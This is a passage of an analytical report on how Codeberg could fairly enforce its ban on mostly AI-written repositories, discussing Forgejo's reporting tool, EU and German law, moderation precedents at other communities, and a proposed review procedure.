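The copyright and safety concerns are more useful for deciding what counts as human-written than for choosing a percentage. A programmer who has restructured an AI draft and tested the result has probably made creative choices and understands the code, so moderators could reasonably count it as human-written. Renaming a few variables requires neither creative choices nor an understanding of the code. An AI translation of a programmer's own C program into Rust could also stay if the programmer had checked it, because their copyright in the program continues and they know what the code should do.

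This approach cannot save a project that an agent clearly wrote from start to finish, such as C.

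## How moderators can reach fair decisions

Moderators applying the "mostly" clause can mistakenly remove a project that people wrote or leave one online that an agent wrote. A developer whose project is wrongly removed loses its address, its bug reports and perhaps a reputation for honesty. An AI-written project that stays online uses some of Codeberg's disk space and build time, which Codeberg can limit without knowing who wrote the code. A fair procedure should therefore leave some AI-written projects in place rather than risk removing hand-written ones.

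### False accusations and hostile reports

The false accusations that Codeberg complains of also affect people who put real effort into analysing a bug or suggesting an improvement. Until July 2026, someone falsely accused might have had a pull request rejected, but now they could lose a repository.

Soon after the vote, some users worried that people with a grudge against a developer would report the developer's work as AI-generated. The developer would then have to show that an AI had not written it, and the accuser could dismiss any drafts or notes as AI-generated too. There is no public evidence that this has happened on Codeberg.

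Reporters can also be wrong without malice. If a popular post names a project, dozens of people may report it in good faith after looking at the same screenshot, so their reports amount to only one piece of evidence.

### How a report reaches a moderator

Forgejo, the software that Codeberg runs on, had no built-in way to report abuse until version 13.0, announced on 16 October 2025 (Forgejo, 2025). Users can report repositories, accounts, organisations, issues, pull requests and comments. The feature is off until a site's administrators enable it, according to Forgejo's *Moderation tools*. Codeberg has probably enabled it, because it helped to bring the feature about. Its 2025 post *We stay strong against hate and hatred* says the association had worked with the NLnet foundation and secured funding for moderation tools.

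To report a repository, a user opens a menu on its page, chooses a category and writes an explanation. In December 2025, the Forgejo code had four categories: spam, malware, illegal content and other violations of the platform's rules. A complaint about AI-written code belongs in the last category. The explanation can be up to 500 characters long, or about 80 words. That is enough to link to two or three commits, but the form also accepts complaints without evidence.

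The report then appears in a list for administrators. If several people have reported the same repository, the list shows the first report and a counter. Forgejo ignores a second report from the same account while the first is open, so one person would need several accounts to raise the count. But sixty readers of an angry forum post could easily raise it. Moderators should ignore the counter and look at what the reports contain.

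An administrator can mark a report as handled or ignored, suspend the account, or delete the repository. Deleting the repository also closes all reports about it. The documentation doesn't describe a step for telling the owner about a report or asking for a reply. A moderator who wants to hear the owner's side has to write to them separately, which takes longer than deleting the project.

Moderators also need to keep reports long enough to settle disputes. In *Abusive content reporting*, floss4good explains that Forgejo's developers designed the reporting feature so that reported content stays available for review even if the user deletes it. But administrators can also set Forgejo to delete closed reports automatically, and the documentation's example keeps them for 168 hours, or one week. That would be too short for disputes about AI use. If a project owner appealed after ten days, the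 report would be gone, and moderators could not tell whether the reporter had a history of baseless reports.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) probably covers Codeberg. The Act regulates services that store or transmit other people's content and are "normally provided for remuneration". Codeberg charges its users nothing, but "normally" suggests that the type of service matters, and other companies sell code hosting. The European Commission has also applied the Act to Wikipedia, which a nonprofit runs largely on donations. No ruling on Codeberg itself supports this inference.

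The duties depend on the kind of service. Codeberg is a hosting service because it stores code for its users. It is probably also an online platform, because a central part of what it does is show public repositories to everyone at their owners' request. Small enterprises are exempt from most of the extra duties for online platforms. A small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. In a letter to members in late 2025, Codeberg reported having two part-time employees. The exemption was still in force in September 2026, according to EdLaw's *Online-platform gate and protection of minors*.

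Under the EU's definition, a donation-funded association can be an "enterprise", as the exemption requires, if it regularly engages in economic activity. If Codeberg's free service isn't an economic activity, it is hard to see how it could be a service provided for remuneration, and the Act might not apply at all.

| Article | Duty | Does it probably bind Codeberg? |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Set out restrictions clearly, announce significant changes and enforce the rules proportionately | Yes |
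| 15 | Publish a yearly report on moderation | No, because Codeberg is small |
| 16 | Let people report illegal content | Yes, but a breach of the "mostly" clause isn't illegal |
| 17 | Give reasons for a removal or suspension | Yes |
| 20 | Offer a free complaints procedure for at least six months | No, because Codeberg is small |
| 23 | Stop processing notices from people who often send baseless ones | No, because Codeberg is small |

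Under Article 14, the terms must describe restrictions in "clear, plain, intelligible, user-friendly and unambiguous language". "Mostly" is plain, but it is ambiguous for a project that is 60% AI-written if its tests are counted and 37.5% if they are not. A regulator might still accept that no host can foresee every case. The terms must also describe the procedures and tools that moderators use, including human review. Codeberg's blog post announcing the ban does not explain how moderators will investigate a project, and that explanation belongs in the terms anyway.

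The same article requires hosts to be "diligent, objective and proportionate" when they enforce their terms, with due regard to users' fundamental rights. *Using terms and conditions to apply fundamental rights to content moderation* concludes that this requirement could, in principle, give those rights an indirect effect between platforms and users. For a forge, proportionality would most naturally mean trying a smaller measure first, such as asking an owner to run fewer builds. Objectivity would mean treating two similar projects alike even if far more people oppose one than the other.

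Article 16 covers only illegal content, and sharing an AI-written program is legal. But it does cover a report that the program copies GPL code without following the licence, because the Act lists unauthorised use of copyrighted material as an example of illegal content. The reporting form must let people explain the problem, give the content's exact web address, leave their name and email address, and confirm that they are acting in good faith.

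Even a small host can set out a procedure for handling reports. The Bernhard Nocht Institute for Tropical Medicine in Hamburg runs its own forge, and its *Term of Use* describes the procedure in a few lines. Reports should contain the repository's address, a description of the problem and, if possible, evidence. An investigation follows, and any measures must be proportionate. Codeberg could ask for similar details in every report about AI use.

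Article 17 would help an accused owner most. It covers removals for breaking a host's own terms, and small hosts have no exemption. By the time the removal takes effect, moderators must explain:

- what they have restricted, and for how long if there is a limit;
- which facts they relied on, and whether a notice or their own investigation led to the decision;
- whether they used automated tools;
- which term the owner broke, and why the project breaks it;
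- how the owner can contest the decision.

Moderators should name the person who complained only where strictly necessary. The duty to notify users does not apply to deceptive, high-volume commercial content, so Codeberg can still delete casino spam without writing to anyone.

Having to name a term would also stop moderators from quietly enforcing the informal guidelines as if they were terms.

### Unclear terms in German law

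Codeberg's Terms of Use are almost certainly standard terms under German law, since the association wrote them in advance for all its users. Under § 305c(2) of the German Civil Code, the *Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch (BGB)* (2025), doubts about the meaning of standard terms count against the party that set them. § 307 also requires such terms to be clear and comprehensible, as an outline from the University of Potsdam notes, and a court can refuse to apply a term that isn't.

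We can only infer how a court would apply these rules to Codeberg. Suppose moderators removed the project whose AI share depends on whether they count its tests, and the owner sued. The owner would argue that "mostly" has two reasonable meanings and that the court should choose the one that lets the project stay. Codeberg would reply that tests are code, so a project "consists" of them too, and there is no doubt to resolve. The owner's argument is respectable, but it would not help the owner of repository B, the agent-built app with no users, because AI wrote nearly all of B's code by any count.

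The rule in § 305c concerns doubts about what a term means, so it doesn't help when the owner and the moderators agree on the meaning but disagree about who wrote the code.

A ruling against Codeberg under § 307 would do more harm but is probably less likely. If a court found the whole clause too unclear, Codeberg could not use it even against B. But courts accept some open-ended words, and the meaning of "mostly" is obvious in most cases. Codeberg could make the clause easier to defend by publishing a rule on tests, copied libraries and rewritten code.

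Long-standing users might also argue that they never agreed to the new clause. According to the Potsdam outline, standard terms become part of a contract only if the other party was told about them, could read them and agreed. The banner on Codeberg's site gave users notice of the clause in July, but it is less certain that people who simply kept using their accounts have agreed to it.

### The Facebook rulings of 2021

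On 29 July 2021, Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided two cases about posts that Facebook had deleted as hate speech. According to *German court imposes rules on Facebook when blocking accounts* (Nikolik, 2021), the court held that Facebook may prohibit legal content. Facebook lost because its terms did not commit it to telling users about a deletion, at least afterwards, or to warning them before it blocked their accounts. *Federal Supreme Court finds Facebook terms of use ineffective* (Etteldorf, 2021) adds that Facebook had to give users the reason, a chance to respond and a new decision.

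The court reviewed Facebook's rules as standard terms, as the Bundestag's research service also notes in its summary of the case. Codeberg's rules are open to the same kind of review. The legal scholar Tobias Lutzi describes how German civil courts had already been checking platform rules for fairness for some years, including rules that weren't about deleting posts. In 2018, for example, a Berlin court decided that platforms could not use their terms to make people register under their real names.

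Codeberg would have good arguments against applying the rulings in full. It is a small nonprofit, whereas Facebook is one of the largest companies in the world. The Facebook cases were about political speech, and a photo app expresses an opinion less directly, if at all. A programmer can also push a Git repository to another forge within minutes, while a Facebook user cannot take their audience with them. A German court would probably still expect notice and a chance to reply, but it might be more flexible about the details. Other law might apply to users abroad. In *Hassredevorwurf* (IPRspr, 2021), the court treated the Facebook agreement as a consumer contract under the law of the user's home country.

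It is also unclear whether removing a repository is more like deleting a post or blocking an account. Losing one of 40 repositories resembles a deleted post, for which the court accepted notice afterwards, but losing an only repository that holds a program with 300 open issues is closer to losing the account. Codeberg does not need to settle this, because an AI-written app is rarely so urgent a problem that moderators must remove it before asking the owner about it.

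Codeberg's terms also include a broad power to suspend accounts, but using it would be a poor shortcut. *Per the service's terms, you may not express negative opinions about them* (Dr_Jeff, 2026) quotes Codeberg's warning that "any account can get suspended at any time" for activities that harm the association. The title overstates what that sentence prohibits, but the sentence does give moderators wide discretion. If they used it against a suspected vibe coder without a warning or a hearing, they would repeat the procedure for which Facebook lost.

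### Stack Overflow, Wikipedia and GNOME

Other volunteer communities have had to decide what evidence of AI use is good enough. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned answers written with ChatGPT in December 2022. At the end of May 2023, the company that runs the site told its volunteer moderators to stop most removals and suspensions for suspected AI use. The company believed moderators were wrongly punishing too many genuine contributors, partly because AI detectors were unreliable. The moderators thought the new standard of evidence was too strict for them to enforce the ban, and many went on strike on 5 June.

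The strike ended in August, after the two sides negotiated which signs of AI use moderators could act on. The ban on AI-generated answers remained. Both sides had wanted to keep bad answers off the site, but they had no shared standard of evidence until the dispute forced them to write one. Codeberg is in a similar position, but it has had no disputed removals so far.

Wikipedia's editors chose evidence that is easier to check. In August 2025, the English edition adopted a criterion that lets administrators delete an unreviewed LLM-generated page without the usual discussion of at least a week. The page must contain a sign that any reasonable human review would have caught, such as text meant for the person who wrote the prompt ("Here is your article"), references to works that do not exist, or citations unrelated to the subject. Signs such as a promotional tone are not enough for fast deletion,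 because people write like that too. Editors can still nominate those pages for an ordinary discussion.

Volunteers at GNOME, which makes a desktop for Linux, review extensions before publishing them on its website. In December 2025, GNOME added a rule against AI-generated extensions to its review guidelines. Developers may learn from AI or use it for code completion, but they should be able to explain what they submit. Reviewers reject submissions with large amounts of unnecessary code, an inconsistent style, calls to functions that do not exist, or comments that read like prompts. Developers can correct the code and resubmit it.

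Wikipedia and GNOME both describe the problem as AI-generated content, but their reviewers mostly look for defects and signs that nobody checked the work. An invented reference is a good reason to reject a page even if a person invented it, so the decision may still be right when the reviewer is wrong about the author. When Stack Overflow's moderators removed an answer only because it sounded like ChatGPT, a mistake about the author made the removal wrong too.

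Codeberg's moderators could look for similar defects. A README might include instructions to install a package that nobody has published, or the tests might call functions that the program does not contain. These signs would justify a closer look and could help moderators decide which AI-written side projects to stop tolerating. Moderators would still have to determine who wrote the program, because a careless person's program may have all of these defects and still comply with the clause. Codeberg would have to change the rule to remove projects for lack of review.

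### A procedure for repository B

The table sets out one possible procedure for the agent-built app. Codeberg has announced very little of it.

| Step | What happens to B | Where the step comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Report | A user links to the release page and two commits | Forgejo provides the form; requiring links is a proposal |
| First check | A moderator asks whether Codeberg would tolerate B even if AI wrote all of it | Proposal, using Codeberg's informal guidelines |
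| Evidence | The moderator looks at build minutes, storage and traces of AI use | Codeberg has announced decisions by case but no method |
| Question | The owner gets 14 days to reply | Proposal; the Facebook rulings point the same way |
| Decision | Two moderators agree and give written reasons | Reasons are probably a legal duty; the second moderator is a proposal |
| Time to move | The code stays online for 60 days | Codeberg has said owners need not move right away; the period is a proposal |
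| Appeal | Somebody new looks at the case | Proposal |

The first check would save the most work. If somebody reports repository C, the 300-line script, a moderator can close the report at once, because Codeberg will probably tolerate a small script whether a person or an AI wrote it. The owner never has to defend themselves, and a hostile reporter gains nothing. Repository B fails this check because of its nightly builds. If each night's eight release files total 200 MB, B exceeds Codeberg's 1.5 GiB threshold for packages and attachments on the ninth night.

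The moderator can deal with that before asking who wrote the project. They could send B's owner a short message asking them to build once a week and delete old releases. GitHub has a comparable rule, under which it may delete repositories that strain its servers after giving the owner advance notice. If B's owner agrees, the moderator can close the case.

Suppose the owner refuses and insists on all eight platforms every night. The moderator now has to look at authorship. The repository has an AGENTS.md file, three plans that match the commits following them, and a first commit of 18,000 lines. None of this is proof, but it justifies asking the owner about authorship. Owners can rewrite a repository's history, so the moderator should save a copy of the relevant commits before contacting the owner.

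The moderator should ask the owner an open question, such as "How did you make this program, and which parts did a person write or substantially rewrite?" Asking "Did you use AI?" wouldn't help, because the clause allows AI-assisted code. The moderator should also list the evidence, so that the owner can explain it. An owner who wrote the core by hand could send an older version or describe how it works. An owner who doesn't reply may be on holiday, so the moderator should send a reminder before drawing any conclusion.

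If the owner denies that an agent wrote most of the program, a second moderator should review the evidence without knowing the first one's conclusion. The project should stay if the moderators disagree, if it would count as "mostly" AI-written under only one way of counting, or if the case rests on a detector's score. Some AI-written projects will remain because their owners lie convincingly, a risk SourceHut also accepts under its honour system.

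A decision against B might read as follows:

> Your project can't stay on Codeberg. Item 7 of § 2 (1) of our Terms of Use does not allow projects that mostly consist of AI-written code. You told us on 3 March that Codex wrote "basically everything", and the plans in your repository fit that. We looked at the project because a user reported it, and we did not use an AI detector. The nightly builds stop today because of their cost. Your code and issues will stay online for 60 days so that you can move them. If you think we are wrong, you can reply within 30 days, and somebody who had no part in this decision will review it.

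The builds can stop immediately because running them costs Codeberg money. Keeping the code for another two months costs very little, and the owner needs that time to export issues and tell people about the new address. Moderators should not use Forgejo's delete function until the appeal is over, because a successful appeal is worth little if nobody can restore the project.

Codeberg has enough people to have an appeal heard by a Presidium member who was not involved in the original decision. Its members elected eight people to the Presidium for 2025 to 2027, three of whom also form the Executive Board. Under the Digital Services Act, larger platforms must accept complaints for six months and cannot let software alone decide them. Codeberg is probably free to set a shorter deadline.

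All of this takes volunteers' time. Codeberg had more than 300,000 repositories in late 2025. If users reported one in a thousand each year, moderators would get about 300 reports. If half of those ended at the first check after five minutes and the rest took two hours each, the work would take a little over 310 hours a year, or six hours a week. That is a lot for a small team, but most of the time would go to contested projects, where a mistake does the most harm.

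Moderators could save more time by acting against people who misuse the form. Article 23 of the Digital Services Act, from which Codeberg is probably exempt, offers a sensible model. The platform first warns someone who frequently sends baseless notices, then stops processing their notices for a while. It considers the number of baseless notices, their share of all the notices the person sent, how serious the misuse was and, where possible, what the person intended. Someone who files 40 reports, 38 of them baseless, should get a warning, while someone who is wrong about two reports out of three has probably just made a mistake.

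Codeberg can avoid some disputes by answering developers' questions before they publish. Before publishing Puu OS, a Linux desktop set up for running LLMs, the developer Jarkko Sakkinen publicly asked Codeberg whether its AI policy allowed it. He had spent at least five months building it by hand, but he had good reason to ask because the informal guidelines are stricter than the clause about LLM tools. Codeberg already has a public repository where users request more storage or access to its CI/CD. It could add a form there for questions like his and leave the answers online for developers with similar projects.
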